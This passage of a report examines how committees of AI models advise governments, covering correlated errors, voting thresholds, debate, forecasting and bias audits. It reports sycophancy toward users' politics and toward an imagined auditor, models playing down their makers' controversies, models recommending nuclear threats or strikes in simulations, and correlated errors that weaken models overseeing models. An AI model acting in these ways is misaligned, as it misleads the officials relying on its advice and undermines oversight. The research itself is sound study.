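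For 20 members who are each right 90% of the time, the term with $q$ is almost zero and the last term is 0.9¹⁹ × 2.9, or about 0.39. The user therefore sees a split 61% of the time, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Members who are wrong 10% of the time give, on average, two wrong answers out of 20. For nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the user sees a split 80% of the time and the majority is right 90% of the time.

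The chance of a split and the chance of a correct majority both rise towards 100% as the committee grows, and member accuracy determines which rises faster. In a large committee, the chance of no split shrinks roughly like $p^K$, the chance that everyone is right. A wrong majority most often comes from a nearly even vote. There are roughly $2^K$ ways to divide the members like that, each with probability about $(pq)^{K/2}$, so the chance of a wrong majority shrinks like $(2\sqrt{pq})^K$. The two rates are equal when $p = 2\sqrt{pq}$, which means $p = 4q$, or an accuracy of 0.8.

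At an accuracy of 0.8 or above, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 0.8, a split becomes more likely once the committee is large enough. If the software settles ties by tossing a coin, that first happens with 14 members at an accuracy of 0.7 and with six at 0.6. A split committee can still be right, and with 14 members at an accuracy of 0.7 it is both split and right 89% of the time. The formula applies to accuracy on one question, so 0.8 isn't a pass mark for a model's average test score, which mixes easy questions with hard ones.

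Still, the size of the split matters. With 14 members at 70%, the majority is right 93.8% of the time before anyone sees the votes. Once the user sees that the vote was 8–6, the chance drops to 84.5%. Six votes on one side cancel six on the other, which leaves two members who agree. Two agreeing members are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, and 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) is 0.845. In general, a majority with a lead of $d$ votes is right with probability

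$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}$$

Only the size of the lead matters, so a vote of 101–99 deserves the same trust as one of 8–6, while 11–3 makes the majority 99.9% likely to be right. A councillor who becomes more doubtful after an 8–6 vote is therefore reasoning correctly, though experiments are needed to show whether people adjust by the right amount. If the chair model's report contains only "the committee recommends closure", the councillor can't see the lead and so can't make this adjustment.

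These figures assume independence, and correlated members usually agree more often than independent ones would. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 members with an accuracy of 70% and a shared component in their judgements. Independent members split on 95% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between leanings, members split on only 63%, and the chance that all 14 were wrong together rose from one in 20 million to about one in 66. If a committee splits less often than the formula predicts, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal members, its errors may be correlated. Sasahara and colleagues also advise software designers to keep a minority's warning of serious harm visible, even when the program reports a single answer. For example, if two of 14 members warn that dialysis patients depend on the bus, the size of the majority is a poor reason to hide that warning.

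### Approval thresholds and hierarchies

The analysis so far has treated the two possible mistakes as equally bad. In government they rarely are. Approving an unsafe building, for example, is worse than delaying a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study organisations that decide whether to accept projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. In their committees, all $n$ members judge each project, and the committee accepts it if at least $k$ approve.

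Suppose the town gives small grants to local groups, and three members judge each application. Each approves 80% of the good applications and 20% of the bad ones, and their errors are independent. The threshold then decides which mistake the town makes more often:

| Approvals needed | Good applications accepted | Bad applications accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% |
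| Three of three | 51.2% | 0.8% |

With 100 good and 100 bad applications, requiring three approvals instead of two stops about 9.6 more bad grants but rejects about 38.4 more good ones. The stricter rule is better only if a bad grant does more than four times as much harm as a missed good one. By the same reasoning, one approval should be enough if a bad grant does less than a quarter as much harm. Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is best when members make both kinds of mistake equally often and an average project would neither gain nor lose money.

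The best threshold rises as members join, but more slowly than the committee grows. When both kinds of mistake are equally likely, it rises by about one for every two extra members.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a hierarchy accepts a project only if every level approves it, so it makes the same decisions as a committee that requires unanimity, but with fewer evaluations. A committee of three needs 300 evaluations for 100 applications. If half the applications are good, the lowest level of a three-level hierarchy passes 50 upwards and the middle level passes 34, so the hierarchy needs only 184 evaluations. The opposite arrangement, which they call a polyarchy, accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. Their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), compares these two extremes.

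Evaluation costs are central to the theory because without them, Sah and Stiglitz write, an organisation could easily make perfect decisions by adding evaluators. Sah (1991) makes a similar point about engineering, where enough unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system, but only if their number, and hence their cost, is infinite. The case for committees at every level of government depends partly on models being cheap, which seems to remove this obstacle. But the result also assumes that evaluators are independent. When their errors are correlated, extra members stop helping long before their cost becomes a problem.

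Sah and Stiglitz also assume that members pass on only a yes or a no, and that how well each member judges does not depend on how the organisation is structured. Officials can send detailed reasons upwards, which should help. But an official who knows that two more levels will check an application may read it less carefully, and then the calculation is too optimistic.

### Errors that cluster on bad applications

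Li and Hai add correlated errors to this theory and let the correlation differ between good and bad cases. Such a difference is plausible because a well-written but false budget may lead every model to misjudge a bad application, while good applications are misjudged for unrelated reasons.

This changes the best threshold. In the grant example, suppose all three members share one answer on half of the bad applications but on only a fifth of the good ones. When they share an answer, the threshold makes no difference, since the vote is 3–0 or 0–3. Moving from two approvals to three now stops only 4.8 more grants per hundred bad applications, and it rejects 30.7 more per hundred good ones. The stricter rule is better only if a bad grant does more than 6.4 times as much harm as a missed good one, up from four times when the members' answers were independent. A town that considers a bad grant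 five times as harmful would wrongly choose unanimity if it assumed independence.

Unanimous approval can be worse evidence than a vote with one dissenter. In an extreme case, nine members each approve 75% of good applications and 25% of bad ones. Their errors are independent on good applications, but on bad ones they all share an answer 30% of the time. All nine then approve about 7.5% of the good applications and 7.5% of the bad ones, so unanimity gives no information about quality. An 8–1 vote to approve is excellent evidence that an application is good, because it shows the members were not all repeating one answer. Li and Hai find a milder form of this effect when they give bad cases a higher correlation in their model.

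They also tested whether allowing for correlation improves decisions. They had 28 models approve or reject items with known answers in four areas: factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. They estimated error rates and correlations from half the items, used these estimates to choose thresholds, and measured the losses on the other half. The loss counted both accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one, with different weights for accepting a bad item.

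Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is, while still assuming the models were independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlation as well cut it to 50.77. These last two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but about four fifths of the improvement came from taking the severity of the mistakes into account. A town that has never measured its models' correlations can therefore still reduce its loss substantially by deciding which mistake is worse before it sets the threshold.

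### Three levels and one model

The town's grants might also pass through a hierarchy, in which an officer recommends, a manager approves and the councillors sign off. Suppose 1,000 good and 1,000 bad applications arrive, and each level approves 80% of the good ones it sees and 20% of the bad ones. If the three levels judge independently, the officer passes on 800 good and 200 bad applications, the manager passes on 640 and 40, and the councillors accept 512 and 8.

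Suppose every level gives the application to the same model and follows its answer. If the model always answers the same way, the officer again passes on 800 good and 200 bad applications, and the manager and the councillors approve all of them. The town funds 200 bad applications instead of eight, although all three levels approved each one. Replacing the model with a committee of nine would change the error rates, but the second and third consultations would still add nothing.

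Some variation between runs helps only a little. If the model gives all three levels the same answer on 90% of applications and independent answers on the rest, the town funds 771 good applications and 181 bad ones. Even this may overstate the benefit, since Li and Hai found almost total correlation when they asked the same model again.

The town now funds 800 good applications, 288 more than with three independent levels, but it also funds 192 more bad ones. It is therefore worse off only if a bad grant does more than one and a half times as much harm as a missed good one. But a town that asks for three approvals presumably wants to keep bad applications out, and it loses most of that protection without changing its rules.

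An independent check at one level restores much of it. If the councillors judge the applications themselves, as accurately as the model but with independent errors, bad grants fall from 200 to 40 and good ones from 800 to 640. The manager's record can also reveal the problem. An independent manager would turn down 320 of the 1,000 applications that the officer passes on, while a manager who follows the officer's model turns down none. Outsiders could easily mistake the lack of rejections for proof that the officer does excellent work.

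### Questions without an agreed answer

All these calculations assume that one option is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the theory's "main metaphysical assumption". There is a correct answer to whether more than 50 patients would miss appointments, even if nobody knows it yet, but reasonable people disagree about how much the town should pay to prevent that, because it is a question of value.

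Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem doesn't require those answers to be independent of human beings, only of the vote itself, so a standard that a society had already agreed on would do. If the town had a settled policy of paying up to £500 to prevent a missed appointment, a committee could be right or wrong about whether the bus meets that standard. Without such a standard, there is no accuracy $p$ to put into the formulas, and nobody can measure an error correlation. Nine models may all favour closure because their developers trained them towards similar values, and their agreement can't show that those values are right for the town.

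Many decisions mix the two kinds of question, and the result can then depend on what the members vote on. Suppose the councillors decide to close the route only if the subsidy exceeds £10 per passenger and most passengers could travel another way. One model thinks both claims are true, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. If the models vote on closure, the route stays open by two votes to one. If they vote on each claim separately, both claims pass by two votes to one and the route closes. Which method is more reliable depends on whether the models are better at judging the separate claims or the overall conclusion. An advantage of voting on the claims is that the councillors keep control of the rule that connects them to closure.

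Someone must also decide which questions have a correct answer. Sasahara and colleagues regard this as a governance decision and would not leave it to an AI system alone. A program that treats the fairness of closing a bus service as a factual question would report the minority's view as a probable error, even though the minority may only disagree about what the town owes its passengers.

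## Tests of committees on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure a committee's accuracy only on questions whose answers they know. They put each question to several models, combine the answers and compare the committee's score with a single model's. The result depends on which model they choose for the comparison. A committee usually beats its average member and often beats one model that answers many times, but it rarely beats its best member.

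### Committees and their best members

Kohli's nine models, which were worth about two independent votes, came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the four tests, each model read a pair of sentences and judged whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the bus was empty" contradicts "twelve people were on the bus". In the third test, the models chose which of two explanations fits a situation better. The correct answer in these three tests was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. In the fourth, the models picked the better of two chatbot answers. Each test had 1,000 items, and the majority's answer counted as the committee's.

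| Task | Committee of nine | Best member | Prediction for independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Better explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The committee beat its best member only on the first set, by two items in a thousand, which could easily be chance. However, nobody can tell which member is best until the answers are known. The average member was right on 67.5% of the first set, so a user who would otherwise have picked a member at random gained 4.5 percentage points by using the committee. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues, whose 2024 study favoured committees, compared them with the average member.

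All nine models were wrong on 51 items of the first set. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimity was still a useful sign that an answer was right. The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest.

Kohli also tested ways to improve the committee's accuracy. Giving accurate members more weight, or estimating each member's reliability statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the committee's score and the score predicted for independent members. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the committee's accuracy on the first set from 72.0% to 69.2%. Removing Gemini, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the committee's accuracy by 1.3 points.

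Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. If 55 annotators choose one label and 45 another, a model that chooses the less common label hasn't made much of a mistake. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because on the 179 items where at least 80 annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth fewer than three independent votes.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found the same pattern in small models, with up to 14 billion weights. The models were given the correct answers to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and judged whether solutions were right. Phi-4, the best of 16 models, was right in 89.55% of 64,824 verdicts. Laddha and colleagues then tested all ten possible committees of three from the five best models. The best committee scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone, with three times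 as many requests. The worst scored 88.82%.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models mark essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and compared the marks with human ones. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside Jev, a program that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They expected Jev to make different mistakes because its design is so different. But on the items behind Jev's 84 most confident wrong marks, the three language models gave the same wrong mark in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). Independent errors would have matched about half the time.

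The human raters had disagreed about most of those items, so some of the marks may be defensible. Still, no committee's combined verdicts were clearly more accurate than those of its best member.

### Shared errors across companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different companies' models make different mistakes, using more than 350 models. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

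Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard this added only about two points. Accuracy had a larger effect. When either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the pair gave the same wrong answer about five points more often in cases where both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend. Replacing every member of a council with a stronger model should therefore improve its answers, but the benefit of using a committee instead of a single model may shrink.

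Models from different companies aren't necessarily different. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

Shared errors also affect how models review each other. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark others, and each marker scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A chair model is likely to accept a member's mistake for the same reason.

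In another experiment, 20 simulated firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but the result suggests that a person who asks a second model for advice will often get the same opinion.

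### Agreement as a sign of reliability

The most favourable evidence for committees comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model, Qwen3-235B, write twelve answers to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition, taking the most common answer gave 11 correct results, and letting the model score its own answers gave 9. A committee of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solved each problem separately, and choosing the answer most of them agreed on gave 17. This was the highest score possible, because Qwen's twelve answers included a correct one for only 17 problems.

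The committee also did well when it answered directly. Its four answers solved 21 of the 30 problems, while the most common of 32 answers from a single model solved 13. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.47 between models from different companies.

That 0.47 is no lower than the correlations Kohli measured, yet Liu's committee gained much more. The likely reason is that two models can both fail at a mathematics problem and still give different wrong numbers. Liu writes the chance that all $M$ members agree on the same wrong answer as

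$$s^{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^{M}\big]$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a member gets a question right, $s$ is the chance that a wrong member gives the most tempting wrong answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over easy and hard questions. Suppose each of four members has a 40% chance of solving a hard problem. All four then fail with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. If each wrong member has a 30% chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer, all four give it only 0.1% of the time. But a yes-or-no question, such as whether the town should close the route, has only one wrong answer, so $s$ is 1 and all four give that answer 13% of the time.

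Liu's results fit this explanation. On 500 mathematics problems, all four models agreed on 85% and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate science, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. Some of the errors came from tendencies that all the models shared, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit when the question required another. The committee's overall score on GPQA was 37%, where guessing would score 25%. This is very low for models of that strength, so something in the set-up probably reduced the scores, and the comparisons between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

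Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the others are much weaker. The committee is more useful to someone who doesn't know which member is strongest, or who wants to know when to stop and check. Liu also reduced the number of requests by asking two models first and adding the other two only when the first two disagreed. This matched the full committee's accuracy on the 500 problems with an average of 2.2 requests per problem instead of four.

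### Debate and the plain vote

Discussion succeeded in an early test with a model that is now out of date. Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, put 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam to five copies of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. When the copies disagreed, a facilitator program summarised their reasoning, wrote a question about the point in dispute and asked them all to answer again. It repeated this until all five agreed.

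The final answers were right 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for a majority vote before discussion. Among 65 questions that went to discussion, the copies corrected 10 of 19 wrong majorities and overturned 2 of 46 right ones. In an earlier study, a single GPT-4 scored between 86% and 90% on the different parts of the same practice exam.

Discussion never produced the right answer unless at least one copy had given it at the start. Because the copies talked until they agreed, they were unanimous about their 17 wrong answers as well as their 308 right ones. A doctor who saw only the final answer would have had no warning that it was wrong. The initial votes would have shown disagreement in most of the 17 cases, since all five copies had started with the same wrong answer on only seven questions.

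Later tests were less favourable. Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. A single copy averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. The difference between the vote and that form of debate was greatest in arithmetic, where they scored 99% and 76%. Laddha and colleagues found that every form of debate they tried scored below its strongest member working alone. They suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the members little to discuss, so a member can abandon a right verdict after seeing a confident wrong one.

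Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model of how members change their minds. Each member has a tally of support for each answer and adds to it the answers it sees. The tally behaves like Pólya's urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Suppose the urn starts with seven white balls for the right answer and three black ones for a wrong answer. The expected share of white balls after one draw is

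$$0.7\times\tfrac{8}{11}+0.3\times\tfrac{7}{11}=0.7$$

The share of members with the right answer may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it doesn't change. In the experiments, too, the members' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. But debate does make their answers more alike, so their errors are less likely to cancel out in the final vote.

This model leaves out the quality of the arguments, since each member only counts the answers it sees. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which members infer the concept behind each other's answers. In that theory, debate beats a vote under certain conditions.

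Medicine may meet those conditions better than arithmetic does. It was one of the subjects in which Choi and colleagues found that debate scored higher than the vote, by up to two points. A medical case contains many facts, so one member can point to a symptom that another has overlooked. The facilitator's questions may also have helped the copies of GPT-4 by directing them to the exact point on which they disagreed.

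### Forecasts by groups of models

Forecasting resembles policy advice more closely than exams do, because nobody yet knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. Douven (2026) recounts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, though, the test could have missed a considerable difference.

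The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a stronger claim. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of prediction. Cassi, one of the systems the institute credits with matching them, is partly a committee. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and writes the final forecast. Good Judgment, the company that the superforecasters work with, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Even if the two are now equal, Cassi's score doesn't show how much the committee contributes, since most of the system's accuracy may come from the searches.

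A committee can also make forecasts worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well 20 models predicted the success of new ventures. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone beat every combination tried, including the top three models and all 20 together. Adding the best human expert to Gemini also made its forecasts worse.

Yet *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more than a stronger one that makes the same errors as they do. Suppose a forecaster has an average squared error of 1. Averaging its forecasts with those of an identical forecaster leaves the error at 1. Averaging them with those of a forecaster whose error is 2, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, lowers it to (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75. The weaker forecaster stops helping once its own error reaches 3. Members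 can therefore differ in strength only up to a limit, which is lower when their errors are correlated.

Discussion also seems to improve forecasts only when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three frontier models from different families became significantly more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts. Copies of one model did not improve after the same process, and giving the models extra background information didn't help either.

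Differences between models are harder to measure in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single source with some noise. But this figure exaggerates their similarity, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Even two forecasters who picked unrelated numbers between 40% and 60% would have an error correlation of about 0.99 on questions equally likely to end in yes or no.

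Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave them about 11 points too high even if the models' errors were uncorrelated, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The models were less accurate than Metaculus's human forecasters. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and the human crowd scored 0.08.

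### From test questions to decisions

Parts of the bus case resemble the tests in which committees did well. The subsidy per passenger has one correct value, a person can check the calculation step by step, and models that make mistakes will probably get different wrong numbers. Computer programs are similar. When Liu's models wrote programs that all behaved the same way, 95% of the programs passed further tests, compared with 53% when the programs behaved differently. If the town's models disagree about the subsidy, an officer knows to recheck the calculation.

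A committee is less promising for the recommendation itself. With a choice between "close" and "keep", wrong answers have little room to differ, so models that share a mistake are likely to give the same recommendation. The tests also supply all the evidence a model needs. An exam question about a patient includes the relevant symptoms, and an annotated pair of sentences can be judged on its own. But the bus question comes with the August passenger counts, and no form of voting can correct those.

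Committees can also lack knowledge of local standards. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, on essays by learners of English, human raters put 36% of their marks in the top two of five levels. Jev and the three language models each put no more than about 4% of theirs in those levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that were not in the criteria. A committee that scores grant applications could be harsh in the same way, and its members' agreement would make the low scores look well founded.

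Tests can still help a town choose its adviser. If the town has a few hundred past questions with known answers, such as how passenger numbers changed after a new timetable, it can test which model answers them best and whether a committee does better. Without such questions, using a committee of models of similar strength is a reasonable protection against picking a poor model.

Someone deciding whether to move to another city for a job has no such record to consult. They may make the decision only once, and part of it depends on what they want from life, which has no answer key. Even the factual part is hard to score afterwards, because a person who moves never finds out how staying would have turned out. Similarly, if a town closes the route, nobody learns how many passengers it would have carried the following year.

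## Audits of the advice for bias and invention

Researchers can still audit advice that has no answer key. They ask a model prepared questions, change one detail at a time and compare the answers, which nobody acts on. An auditor could ask about the bus route fifty times on behalf of a left-wing councillor and fifty times on behalf of a right-wing one, with the same passenger counts each time. If the model recommends closure much more often to one of them, the councillor's politics probably made the difference. The audit can't show which recommendation is better, or whether either councillor would have followed it.

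An audit may also not show how a model answers ordinary users. Audits of political bias usually put survey questions to a model and find that it leans left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found the same lean in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of 500 questions that sharply divide American voters. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began with the user claiming to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

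Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the person behind the original questions. The models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers, and in a separate test they usually picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted. Part of the measured lean may therefore be sycophancy towards an imagined auditor. Users who give no hint of their politics still get answers with that lean. All six models shifted in the same direction when the user's politics changed, so a vote among them would have shifted too.

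### Slants that members share

The Dutch data protection authority tested four well-known chatbots as voting advisers before the general election of October 2025, comparing them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that help voters choose a party. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) adds that four other parties almost never came first, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

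An average left-right score would have missed this fault because the two parties nearly balance each other. The authority didn't think anyone intended it. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports the authority's view that the shortcomings follow from how chatbots work.

A committee could make the problem worse. Suppose each of three chatbots names the correct small party 20% of the time and the same large party otherwise. Even if their errors are independent, a majority names the small party only about 10% of the time.

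Giving members opposing roles may not correct a slant they share. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested debates between members with Republican, Democratic and neutral roles. The Republican members drifted towards the neutral position, while the Democratic and neutral members largely kept theirs. A council that gives one member a conservative role may therefore start with a balanced debate that becomes one-sided.

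Discussion can also strengthen an initial bias. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), members quickly converged on a biased answer in tasks such as recommending investments, where they favoured technology companies. Raising the temperature made their answers more varied and weakened the consensus and the bias. Mixing models from different companies doesn't always provide that variety. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling, from different developers, both began by completely disagreeing with a survey statement about university education.

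Using models from different companies should help more when only one company's models have the slant. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models discuss news stories about their own makers and about other companies, and found that some play down their makers' controversies. If a town asked whether to buy software from one of these companies, a rival's model might mention a scandal that the company's own model had played down, provided the chair model kept it in the final advice.

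### Advice in simulated crises

Foreign policy questions have few agreed answers, and bad advice on them can do great harm. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The study varied the country the model was advising, added sentences to some versions of the scenarios and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

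In half the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the share of answers that recommended threatening or using them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Across models, this share averaged 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and the audit has no standard for determining how much of it is bias.

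The same model often changed its advice between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% some runs recommended a nuclear option while others didn't. A vote among repeated runs would remove recommendations that only one or two of the five made, but it would do little about a tendency that persists across runs. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

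A mixed committee would disagree about escalation, where 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly. But every model advised states against seeking nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. That advice may well be right, but on this question consulting all eight models would add almost nothing to consulting one.

Showing every member's recommendation could protect a leader from a false consensus, but it could also present the leader with nuclear threats more often. If eight members each recommend a nuclear option 8% of the time, independently, at least one does so in about half of all crises. The figure would be lower if they tended to do so in the same crises. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal.

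A majority vote can also override the most cautious member. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk of retaliation. In a version where the country was certain to win anyway, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when prompted in English, while GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time. If all nine voted independently at the rates Touchent measured, a majority would launch about 94% of the time. Touchent presented the task as a board game and told the models that their leaders expected to win, partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. These rates therefore don't predict what the models would advise a real government.

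The set-up of a test can matter as much as the model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was in the games with them. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the difference. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Payne's models played leaders instead of advisers, and a single decision in a long game was enough to count, so his rates can't be compared directly with those of Jensen and colleagues.

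Audits also go out of date. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models and found that they often gave China and Russia less aggressive advice than they gave the United States and the United Kingdom. In the 2026 test, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of nine states. The two tests measured different kinds of escalation, so the bias may not have reversed, but a foreign ministry couldn't safely use the 2025 result to correct the advice of newer models.

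### The wording of the question

Officials can themselves slant a model's advice through details that seem harmless. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports small experiments by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Germany and Switzerland. In one, a model answered two emails asking about the evidence on regulating AI. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a politician in the centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked the model to rely on evidence and admit uncertainty. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and told Merz's office that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence both times.

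The party names may not explain the whole reversal, because the emails also raised different worries, the power of large companies in Esken's and the cost of compliance in Merz's. But real officials also word their questions in ways that suggest an answer, as a councillor does by asking about "the empty evening buses".

In another experiment, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university research institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model gave the lower score because the argument seemed implausible coming from the foundation. Many people would instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

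AlgorithmWatch notes that such changes often didn't appear. Michele Loi, who ran the experiments, reports in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) that the ratings didn't change at all in eight of 26 runs. The model also usually rated all the sources in one conversation, so an earlier rating could have influenced a later one. To avoid this, a larger follow-up in the same paper collected 2,976 ratings, each from a separate request. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.64 when it came from the College Republicans and 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. An argument about civil rights scored between 0.72 and 0.74 from either source. The model therefore had no fixed preference for one group, so a user couldn't correct its ratings by adding points to everything from CODEPINK. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind.

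A committee of different models doesn't remove this fault if every member reads the same email. The committee may hide the fault, since several answers that follow the councillor's hint look like independent support. The problem is more likely to show if each member receives a different version of the question, for example one that mentions empty buses, one that mentions hospital patients and one that mentions neither. If the recommendation changes with the version, the councillor knows that the wording influenced it.

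### Places and languages that models know less about

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* tested six models on 15 real bills from Romania, a country that supplies relatively little of their training text. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three of Meta's Llama models. Each was given the changes that a bill would make to the law and asked to write the official statement of reasons for it. Each wrote five versions per bill, 450 texts in all. Another model compared these with the real statements and scored them from 1 to 5 for the arguments they covered, their factual accuracy and their overall closeness.

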